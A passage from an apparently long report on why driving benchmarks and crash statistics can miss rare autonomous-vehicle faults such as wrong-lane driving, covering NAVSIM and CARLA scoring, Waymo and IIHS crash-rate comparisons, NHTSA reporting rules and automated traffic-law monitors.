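Under the original score, training on scenes like this would teach the model to cross the line. Giving driving direction a weight of 2 doesn't prevent this, because the extra progress is worth more than the penalty. Making it a gate would, but a car that correctly went round a broken-down bus would also score zero.

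Zhu and colleagues compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning:

| Planner | Score before | Score after | Direction before | Direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
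| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

After training on the NAVSIM score itself, both ReCogDrive models scored higher but did worse on driving direction. The smaller model's direction score fell by 0.013, which over 12,146 scenes is equivalent to about 160 more scenes with a zero for direction. Qwen-Drive's change was too small to distinguish from chance.

NoRD also trained on the NAVSIM score, and improved on both. It started much lower, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from driving badly, though nobody has tested this.

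These comparisons don't prove that leaving direction out of the score caused the decline, because none of them trained the same planner with and without direction in the reward. Reinforcement learning might have made the ReCogDrive models' plans rougher in general. Their planned paths did become much more jittery, and a jittery path near a centre line will sometimes cross it.

TOAD, a method that searches for higher-scoring plans while the car is driving, gives somewhat stronger evidence because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues always took the candidate with the highest predicted score, one round of searching raised the official score by 0.008 but lowered direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. A later version of TOAD included direction in its search target, and average compliance rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two versions also differ in other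 ways, but these results are what we would expect if leaving direction out of the score mattered.

In a second simulator, the effect of reinforcement learning on driving direction depended on how the simulator moved the car. The planners made a new plan every half second in 288 difficult scenes. When a controller steered the car smoothly along each plan, reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's direction compliance from 0.93 to 0.99. When the simulator moved the car exactly as the plan specified, reinforcement learning lowered compliance from 0.97 to 0.83. The larger model showed the same pattern. So the decline on the NAVSIM scenes is a reason to check direction after training, but it doesn't establish that these planners would spend more time in the opposing lane on a real road.

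People can exploit a score more directly. On the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard, hitting another vehicle multiplies the driving score by 0.60, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*. A car that has completed 70% of its route without an infraction has 70 points. If it finishes the route but hits one vehicle on the way, it gets 60, so when a collision is likely, it can expect a higher score by stopping. Some entrants noticed this and tried to find the best moment to stop. CARLA changed the formula to remove this advantage.

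### Scores that do check direction

The nuPlan benchmark, whose score NAVSIM's closely resembles, uses direction as a gate. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, a toolkit for training driving models, give the limits: full marks for up to 2 metres of travel in oncoming lanes, half marks between 2 and 6 metres, and zero beyond that. In NAVSIM's version of the check, which uses the same limits, the software adds up the distance within each one-second window and marks the worst one. In effect, this makes them limits on speed:

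| Speed in the opposing lane | Distance in one second | Distance in ten seconds | Direction mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (5 km/h) | 1.5 m | 15 m | 1 |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5 m | 50 m | 0.5 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15 m | 150 m | 0 |

The empty-road car fails, as it should. But a car could drive the whole 150 metres in the opposing lane at walking pace and get full marks. Because of the window, a car also gets the same mark for two seconds in that lane as for half a minute at the same speed. A limit on the total distance would penalise the slow car, but also more of the drivers who pass a long row of parked lorries.

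When Charraut and colleagues applied the driving-direction check to recorded human driving, the drivers got 97.91 out of 100, a lower score than four of the six automated planners in the comparison. This is probably because the drivers sometimes went round an obstacle or the map was wrong, rather than because they were worse at keeping to the correct side. A planner with 98% compliance may therefore have few real failures, and the average alone can't separate them from justified manoeuvres.

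NAVSIM's second version also multiplies the score by a driving-direction term, so the empty-road drive goes from 1.0 to zero. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the term's weight as 0 in the original score and 1 in the new one. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* notes that version 2 also filters results against the human recording, which can excuse a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver broke too. That should help with the broken-down bus if the human driver also went round it.

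Version 2 also has a gap, because it penalises travel in oncoming lanes only outside intersections (*CodeWAM*, 2026). The exclusion is probably practical, since lanes cross and overlap inside an intersection and there may be no single correct direction. But cars often get into the wrong lane at intersections, and Zoox searched for its line crossings at or near them. TransFuser loses 0.020 for direction under the original check and only 0.008 under the new one, so the exclusion removes about 60% of its direction penalty. Some of the removed penalties may have been false alarms. If a car turns into the wrong lane and stays there, the check should still catch it after the intersection, but the four-second test may end first.

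The average score can also rise while direction compliance gets worse. The gate gives zero to a scene with serious wrong-way driving, but gains in thousands of other scenes can easily outweigh a few dozen zeros. When Zhu and colleagues applied the version 2 score to the smaller ReCogDrive model's existing plans, the score rose from 0.834 to 0.854 after reinforcement learning, although direction compliance fell from 0.993 to 0.982. Direction compliance therefore has to be checked separately.

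Waymax, a simulator that replays recordings from Waymo's cars, has a "wrong way" test that measures only the distance from the car to the nearest path it could properly take, not the car's direction. The car fails if this distance is more than 3.5 metres. On the empty road, the centres of the two lanes are 3.6 metres apart, so the car fails by 10 centimetres, and it would pass if it drifted 15 centimetres towards the yellow line. On a street with lanes 3.3 metres wide, a car could drive along the exact centre of the opposing lane and still pass. The overall score in *V-Max* uses nuPlan's direction check instead.

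CARLA's treatment of wrong-lane driving has varied. A table in CARLA (2018) lists the average distance a car drove between infractions, with a separate row for "opposite lane". The table shows that one model, trained by reinforcement learning, had trouble with lanes. In its training conditions, it averaged only 110 metres between these infractions, a shorter distance than between its collisions of any kind.

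The later leaderboard combines infractions into one driving score, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps this approach. The fixed penalties in version 1.0 cover collisions, red lights and stop signs, but not driving in the opposing lane. Off-road driving has a separate penalty with no fixed factor. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists a "WrongLaneTest" that people can add to their own scenarios, but a test affects a benchmark's score only if the designers include it and set a penalty for failing it.

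### Failures in undemanding tests

NAVSIM's designers removed the easy scenes because almost any planner passes them. Testers often reason this way, and it saves a lot of time. If a car can merge safely into a tight gap, it should manage a wide one, so testing both seems unnecessary.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether this holds. They ran eight open-source driving systems through simulated merges, lane changes and intersections. In each test, the car had to cross or join the path of an approaching vehicle, with a stationary vehicle beyond. They varied the distances to these two vehicles. Larger distances left more room, so a system that passed one test should also have passed every version with more room.

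All four end-to-end systems broke this pattern in at least one type of scenario, failing a roomier test after passing a tighter one. In those types, the share of tests with such failures ranged from 1.7% (InterFuser, when merging) to 7.3% (MILE, at traffic lights). Of the four systems built in stages, only Apollo did the same, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

Another result suggests how this can happen. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems, merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, because a car that merges ahead of the nearer vehicle is also ahead of the farther one. Waiting was safe here, but the change in behaviour shows that irrelevant details can affect what the system does.

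Systems still failed far more often in hard tests, those close to the point where a car has to choose between going and waiting. One system failed 71.5% of these tests at intersections with yield signs. But a developer who ran only hard tests would miss the scattered failures in cases with plenty of room, which take many tests to find. If 1.7% of those cases fail and the tester picks them at random, it takes about 175 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 7.3% fail, it takes about 40.

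These failures suggest that success in a difficult scene doesn't guarantee success in an easy one. A planner that handles NAVSIM's turns and busy streets could still go wrong on the straight, quiet roads that the benchmark's designers filtered out. However, every test included other vehicles, and none of the failures involved driving down an empty opposing lane.

Li and colleagues would also exclude the empty road. They argue that a test is irrelevant if the car can pass it without changing its speed, since the pass may be pure luck. That is a good reason not to count such passes as evidence of skill, but a failure is still important, because nearly every system should be able to keep to the correct side of an empty road. It would make sense to keep a random sample of easy scenes and look only at the failures.

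### High scores and ordinary hazards

A benchmark's choice of scenes can matter as much as its scoring formula. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, also from 2025, the same group compared its tests with the CARLA leaderboard on the same four systems and found large discrepancies. The leaderboard missed dangers that the group's tests exposed, and it counted some crashes that no car could have avoided.

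*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. It tested two models with high scores on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, on 100 new scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians stepping into the road and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. It kept the same scoring rules and used simulated towns the models had trained in.

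| Model | Bench2Drive score | Score on the new scenarios | Routes completed successfully, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD | 94.70 | 39.95 | 82% and 37% |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 41.00 | 67% and 48% |

Both scores fell by more than half, and the model that had been almost ten points behind finished slightly ahead. Some drop was to be expected, since the new scenarios were meant to be challenging. But roadworks and jaywalkers are routine in cities, and nobody could tell from a score of 94.70 out of 100 that a model would struggle with them. All three of LEAD's red-light violations happened in clear daylight, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain them.

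The models also left their route's lanes, LEAD on 21 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 25. Sahu and colleagues don't separate departures into opposing lanes from other departures, so these aren't counts of wrong-way driving. They do say both models have trouble when roadworks redefine the lanes, which is close to what went wrong with the Waymo in Phoenix.

They also propose a stricter "SafeDriving Score", on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. It halves the result for each collision with a cone or similar object, and takes off a fifth for each crash in which the car didn't brake beforehand. These and the other safety penalties lower LEAD's average only from 39.95 to 36.88. Most of the remaining drop comes from multiplying by a comfort mark of 0.321, so LEAD's low final score mainly reflects jerky driving.

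The empty-road car would get full marks for comfort and no collision penalties. But under the new score, each stretch in which the car is well outside the proper corridor along its planned route reduces the remaining score by 10%. If that corridor follows the right-hand lane, ten such stretches would leave about 35% of the original score.

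## Waymo's crash rate and what collisions per mile can show

Waymo's robotaxis sometimes drive on the wrong side of the road, but they crash much less often than people do. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crash record with how human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

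| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |

These figures imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

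### How Waymo makes the comparison

Dividing crashes by miles isn't enough, because robotaxi companies have to report even small bumps and people often keep quiet about theirs. Waymo's method builds on a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and goes roughly like this:

1. Take the crashes Waymo has reported to NHTSA and keep those in which something touched a Waymo that had no human driver and wasn't parked.
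2. Sort them by outcome, and divide each total by Waymo's mileage.
3. Work out the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
5. For injury crashes, raise the human rate to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

A crash counts equally toward Waymo's crash rate whether or not Waymo caused it. For example, *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

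Most of Waymo's advantage remains without the fifth step. The human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to airbag crashes, where its advantage is also 82%.

Empty cars could also make Waymo's injury figures look better, since they have no occupants to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures suggest that empty cars explain only a small part of the gap.

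Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics instead object to comparing a car full of expensive sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old. They say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021. The critics are right that the average car is a weak baseline, but newer cars with human drivers don't seem to do much better.

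### The insurance institute's estimate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has made a separate estimate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from 1,692 federal reports on all companies' automated vehicles, covering July 2021 to December 2024. They were left with 736 crashes after removing duplicates, incidents away from public roads, incidents with cars under manual control, and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris.

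They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles, for a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

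The sorting is subjective, but it agrees fairly well with other information in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable and only 16% of those they rejected.

The institute and Waymo report nearly the same reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, 81% and 82%. Their estimates of the human crash rate differ much more. In San Francisco, Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the institute used the whole urban area while Waymo gave extra weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either estimate, but a company's advantage depends on which human driving it chooses for comparison.

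Neither comparison shows much about deaths. Human drivers in the institute's data had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over the distance Waymo has driven. A count that small varies a lot by chance, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low.

The institute's estimate isn't fully independent either, since it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for the same calculation. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but warns that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Three researchers can read a few hundred crash descriptions, but reading several thousand a year would be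 much harder.

### What companies have to report

Both estimates depend on the crash reports that NHTSA requires. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death.

A robotaxi company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The company reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It reports crashes with less damage only if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

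A company does not have to report a wrong-lane drive that ends without a crash, however long the drive lasts. But a robotaxi can count as part of a crash without touching anything, if its driving contributed to someone else's collision or somebody alleges that it did.

| What happens while a robotaxi is in the opposing lane | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| It meets nobody | No |
| An oncoming driver brakes hard and stops in time | No |
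| An oncoming driver swerves and scratches a parked car, causing $600 of damage | No |
| An oncoming driver swerves and hits a parked car, causing $3,000 of damage | Yes, in the monthly report |
| The robotaxi hits an oncoming car and an airbag opens | Yes, within five days |

(The two cases with a parked car assume that nobody goes to hospital and no vehicle needs a tow.)

The rules for driver assistance are looser. They don't require a monthly report, and a tow alone doesn't trigger a five-day report. If a Tesla using Full Self-Driving crossed a double yellow line and dented another car, but no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital, the order would not require a report.

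NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year from around 110 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). The agency can also investigate behaviour that has caused no crash, as it did with Waymo's wrong-lane driving in 2024. In July 2026 it wrote to developers about driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes this pattern.

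### A review of 78 serious crashes

The reports also show how Waymo's crashes happen. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
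| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction | 12 |
| Another road user or vehicle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. In four of the crashes with a moving Waymo, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. The review describes no crash in which a Waymo crossed into another vehicle's lane.

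In one of the four unclear cases, a Waymo in Scottsdale ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while the car was moving, and the car stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. In Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk and a cyclist running a red light hit its side. In Phoenix, another vehicle ran into a Waymo that had braked for a dog. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 before hitting a child near a school, and the reviewers wondered whether it should have been going more slowly to begin with.

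The descriptions come from Waymo, which has an interest in how its crashes are presented. A rear-end crash can also be partly the fault of the car in front. In one case, a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there. Still, Teoh and colleagues reached a similar view of 64 earlier crashes, judging that Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of them.

### Two minutes and 18 seconds on US 101

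One of the two crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo began on a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and went round it without a collision. Then the driver of a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup's driver lost control, and the truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

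Understanding AI treats the stop, like most of Waymo's mistakes in the review, as excessive caution. Stopping is usually cautious, but it is hardly cautious in a live freeway lane just past a ramp. The stop fits the definition of an out-of-context failure quite well, because the car was in a marked lane and wasn't about to hit anything, yet any driver coming down the ramp could see that it shouldn't be there.

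The stop was just as wrong before the Honda arrived. If the Honda's driver had found a slightly larger gap, there would have been no crash. A few months later, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area and stopped diagonally across a highway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while cars swerved past. Nobody crashed, so a crash count leaves this stop out, though it includes the earlier, shorter one.

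Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes the US 101 crash for two reasons: it happened on a freeway, and nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair for this comparison, because police records don't count an untouched car as a crashed vehicle when a human is driving it either. But a fleet that often caused other people to hit each other could still look very safe by this method.

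### From wrong-lane drives to crashes

The number of crashes a wrong-lane fault causes depends heavily on what traffic happens to be coming the other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robotaxi fleet makes one ten-second wrong-lane drive per million miles, and that oncoming vehicles arrive at random, travelling at the same speed as the robotaxi.

If 60 oncoming vehicles an hour pass a fixed point on the road, one passes each minute, but the robotaxi meets two a minute because it is driving towards them. In ten seconds it meets 0.33 on average, so the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.33), or about 28%. Suppose also that 5% of the drives that meet a vehicle end in a crash.

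| | 60 oncoming vehicles an hour | 6 oncoming vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average number met in ten seconds | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Chance of meeting at least one | 28% | 3% |
| Chance that the drive ends in a crash | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Distance per crash | About 70 million miles | About 610 million miles |
| Crashes expected in 271 million miles | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The robotaxi makes this mistake equally often in both columns, but it has nearly nine times as many crashes on the busier road. On the quieter road, a fleet covering Waymo's whole distance would drive in the wrong lane about 271 times and still have a 64% chance of no crashes from this cause.

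Real cars should do better than this, because they check for oncoming traffic before crossing a line and brake if they detect any. The 5% could be far too high for a robotaxi that stops at once, or too low for one that meets a fast oncoming car on a bend. But a low crash count can't show whether a fleet seldom enters the opposing lane or often enters it when nobody is coming.

### No collisions in 62 crossings

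Zoox's recall filing with NHTSA reports 62 unnecessary line crossings and no collisions from cars stopping in front of oncoming traffic. By the rule of three, zero collisions in 62 cases is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about 5% per case, so 62 cases are too few to show that the risk is low.

If each crossing has a chance *p* of causing a collision, the chance of getting through *n* crossings without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 4.8% for 62 crossings. Zoox's record of 62 crossings without a collision is therefore compatible with any collision chance from zero up to about 5% per crossing. At the top of that range, three collisions would be typical.

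The rule assumes that the crossings are comparable and independent, which may not be true. Zoox counted partial crossings as well as full ones, and only some ended with the car stopped in front of oncoming traffic. If there were ten of those (the filing doesn't give a number), the absence of collisions is compatible with a collision chance of up to about 26% for each. And if one software fault caused many of the crossings at a few quiet junctions, the 62 cases provide less information than 62 independent ones would.

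A company would need about 3,000 crossings without a collision to show that the chance of a collision is below one in a thousand per crossing. At the pace Zoox recorded, that would take 13 years, and it would be undesirable for a company to collect the data.

By the same rule, the invented fleet would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles on the quieter road for a 95% chance of even one crash from its wrong-lane fault. Someone counting wrong-lane drives instead of crashes would have the same chance of finding one within three million miles.

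### How much does a rare fault matter?

Defenders of crash rates can fairly reply that the fault in this example does very little harm. Even on the busier road, it would add about four crashes to Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes, and Waymo would still be about 82% below the human rate. Crash rates count harm from every cause, including drunk driving, speeding and texting, which robotaxis don't do. A city that banned the cars over a few strange videos might end up with more injured people.

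Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, a US association of state road-safety offices, objects in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

The effect would be larger for serious-injury crashes, because Waymo has had only about three and four more would more than double its total. Head-on crashes tend to be severe, since both vehicles' speeds contribute to the impact. Teoh and colleagues judged five of the six head-on crashes in their data to be worth reporting to the police, or possibly so, compared with 20% of front-to-rear crashes. Six is a tiny sample, but the difference is in the expected direction. Even with four more, Waymo would have about 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A fault like this would have to be much more common or more dangerous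 to cancel that advantage.

This kind of failure could quickly become more common because a fleet shares its software. A person confused by a road closure is only one driver, but when Waymo's software failed to recognise closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, five cars drove into the roadworks on the same day. Waymo's statistical method treats crashes as independent events, so if one fault can cause a cluster of them, the true uncertainty is wider than the published margins. But one update can also fix every car, which is hardly possible with human drivers.

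A long-run average is slow to show a new fault. If a software release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate for ten million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes, and the published advantage would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%, a change too small to notice. Waymo acknowledges that it mostly pools data from all its software versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. It uses separate checks before release to decide whether each version is safe enough, and doesn't present the crash comparison as a way to decide this.

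New cities raise a similar problem. In the invented example, moving the cars from the quiet road to the busy one multiplied their crash rate by nearly nine, though the software stayed the same. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the streets its cars already use, but this can't predict how the cars will perform elsewhere. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations, and that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe.

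Koopman, the safety engineer, goes further and says, according to Infobae, that overall safety dashboards can work as public relations by playing down unusual failures and minor incidents. This seems a little harsh on Waymo, which publishes its data for others to check and is the only robotaxi company whose crash rate the institute could calculate. But he is right that a single percentage for all crashes can hide a particular kind of failure.

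Waymo also publishes its results by type of crash, and wrong-lane driving should show up most clearly in the head-on figures. Its cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds below the human rate to 30% above it. The institute's estimate, based on only three head-on crashes, is even less certain. These totals also don't distinguish crashes in which a Waymo strayed into the opposing lane from those in which another driver strayed into the Waymo's lane.

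## Counting broken traffic rules when nobody is hit

Drivers on US roads have to keep to the right even when nobody is coming the other way, so a count of broken rules can include driving on the left of an empty road. But legislators wrote traffic law for people, who can usually tell a parked lorry from a queue of traffic and recognise a police officer. A computer needs the same rules written as measurements and limits.

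### Turning "keep right" into a check

US states generally require drivers to use the right half of the road, with exceptions for permitted overtaking and going around an obstruction. Drivers must also follow a police officer's directions, even into the opposing lane.

To check all this, a program needs four inputs:

- the car's outline and direction of travel, several times a second
- a map of the lanes, with the permitted direction of each
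- the positions of other vehicles and objects, and whether they are moving
- temporary instructions, such as cones, signs and hand signals

A simple version, with illustrative numbers, could work like this:

1. Count the car as in the opposing lane if any part of it is more than 20 centimetres over the line and it is moving against that lane's direction.
2. Excuse it while a stationary obstruction blocks its proper lane, either alongside or up to 20 metres ahead. Also excuse it while an officer or temporary signs direct traffic into the opposing lane.
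3. Record a violation if the car spends three seconds in a row in the opposing lane without an excuse.

The 20 centimetres allow for small errors in the car's measured position, and the three seconds give it time to move back after an obstruction. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold at every moment or within a set time. The third step then becomes roughly

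always: (in opposing lane and not excused) → within 3 seconds: (out of opposing lane or excused)

On the empty road, the check records a violation after three seconds, when the car has gone 45 metres.

A car passing a double-parked lorry at 5 metres per second might spend seven seconds over the line. The first five seconds are excused because the lorry is just ahead or alongside. The car then takes two seconds to return to its lane, which is within the limit.

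The case of the police officer is harder to handle. Suppose a crash has blocked the right-hand lane, and an officer 100 metres before the crash waves traffic into the opposing lane. A car that obeys and drives at 5 metres per second is still 85 metres from the crash when its three seconds end.

| Situation | Longest time in the opposing lane without an excuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 s | Violation |
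| Passing the lorry | 2 s | No violation |
| Obeying the officer, if the check can't read hand signals | 16 s | Violation |
| Obeying the officer, if it can | 2 s or less | No violation |

Without data on the officer's hand signals, the check penalises the car that obeyed them, and it would record no violation for a car that ignored them and carried on towards the crash. Excusing cars up to 100 metres before an obstruction would fix this case, but it would also let them move over far too early for every parked lorry.

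The time limit involves a similar trade-off. A limit of one second would flag the car that passed the lorry, and a limit of 12 seconds would miss the empty-road drive. Even with a three-second limit, a car travelling at 15 metres per second could repeatedly drive 40 metres in the opposing lane without registering a violation. The exception for obstructions also depends on knowing whether the lorry is parked or queueing, and Zoox's software may have got this wrong.

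### When the map or the cones are wrong

Suppose a city makes a two-way street one-way, but the map still shows the old layout. Both lanes now run in the car's direction, but the check records a violation whenever a car uses the left one. If the city instead makes a one-way street two-way, the check misses cars driving on the wrong side because the old map permits it.

Roadworks can cause the same problem overnight. If cones close the right-hand lane and direct traffic into the left one, a check that doesn't account for the cones flags every car that follows them. It passes a car that drives into the closed lane, because that car is on the right-hand side and travelling in the correct direction.

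Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. A "keep right" check would presumably have passed all three. Catching them would require a separate rule about closed lanes and software that recognises a row of cones as a closure.

A check that relies on the car's own interpretation of the scene repeats the car's mistakes, as with Zoox's labels for stopped vehicles. A company can reduce this problem by rechecking the drive later against other evidence, such as stored video, a newer map or the road authority's list of planned roadworks.

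A cluster of violations in one place often points to a map error, since dozens of drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same block. But cars that share software can all make the same mistake, as five Waymos did in Phoenix on one day in April 2026. Someone still has to look at the pictures to check whether the violations are real.

### Twenty driving systems in 15 scenarios

Writing rules by hand for every road and country takes experts a lot of time, and the rules change. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of the work with a language model. They started with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and a list of 227 tags for describing scenes, such as "T-intersection".

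A provision applies only if the scene has all of that provision's tags. One tagged "urban road" and "work zone" would apply to roadworks in a city, even in the rain, but not to a city street without roadworks. The language model then turns each applicable provision into things the car must or must not do.

Without extra training, the model found nearly all the right tags, but only about one in five of its choices were correct. It often matched provisions to intersections when they only mentioned traffic lights. With the researchers' training method, about three quarters of its choices were correct.

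They also compared the wording of the resulting requirements with the wording of requirements written by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do. The best alternative methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. This is a big improvement, but a monitor that worked out the law for any road by itself would probably still make many mistakes.

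At a national competition in China, Jian and colleagues then tested a monitor on 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads, but a computer fed simulated vehicles and people into each system as if they were there. The monitor, in the boot, received the paths of the car and the simulated traffic and compared them with the legal requirements for each scenario.

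Seventeen of the 20 systems (85%) made manoeuvres that broke the rules on lane markings. These included driving over a double yellow line, switching lanes where a solid white line forbids it, and staying on top of a dashed line for too long. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate.

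The 85% is the share of systems that made such a manoeuvre at least once, not the share of drives that included one. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to induce violations, combining road markings with vehicles that moved at awkward moments. They based the scenarios on real situations in which human drivers often break the law.

A system with a 12% chance of breaking a marking rule in each scenario, independently of the others, would have a 1 − 0.88^15, or about 85%, chance of doing so at least once in 15 scenarios. The result is therefore compatible with systems that broke no marking rule in about seven of every eight scenarios. It doesn't give a rate for ordinary driving, and research systems may perform worse than commercial robotaxis. The published total also combines crossings into opposing lanes with other violations.

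Even so, the test shows that a computer can detect these violations during a drive, even if no collision occurs. But Jian and colleagues leave cases where safety justifies briefly breaking a rule to future systems, and those would include some of the hardest decisions about opposing lanes.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus stops signaling. This rule is unusually easy to check because the lights and stop arm show when it applies, and many buses carry cameras that record violations.

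NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo with no human driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove around the front corner of the bus, passed close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

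Waymo traced the behaviour to an August software release. Its cars have a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. Those cars drove on to get out of its way, according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

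This fits the definition of an out-of-context failure quite well. Making room for a bus is courteous when the bus is about to pull out. But the bus stays stopped while children are getting on or off, and any driver who sees the stop arm should know to wait.

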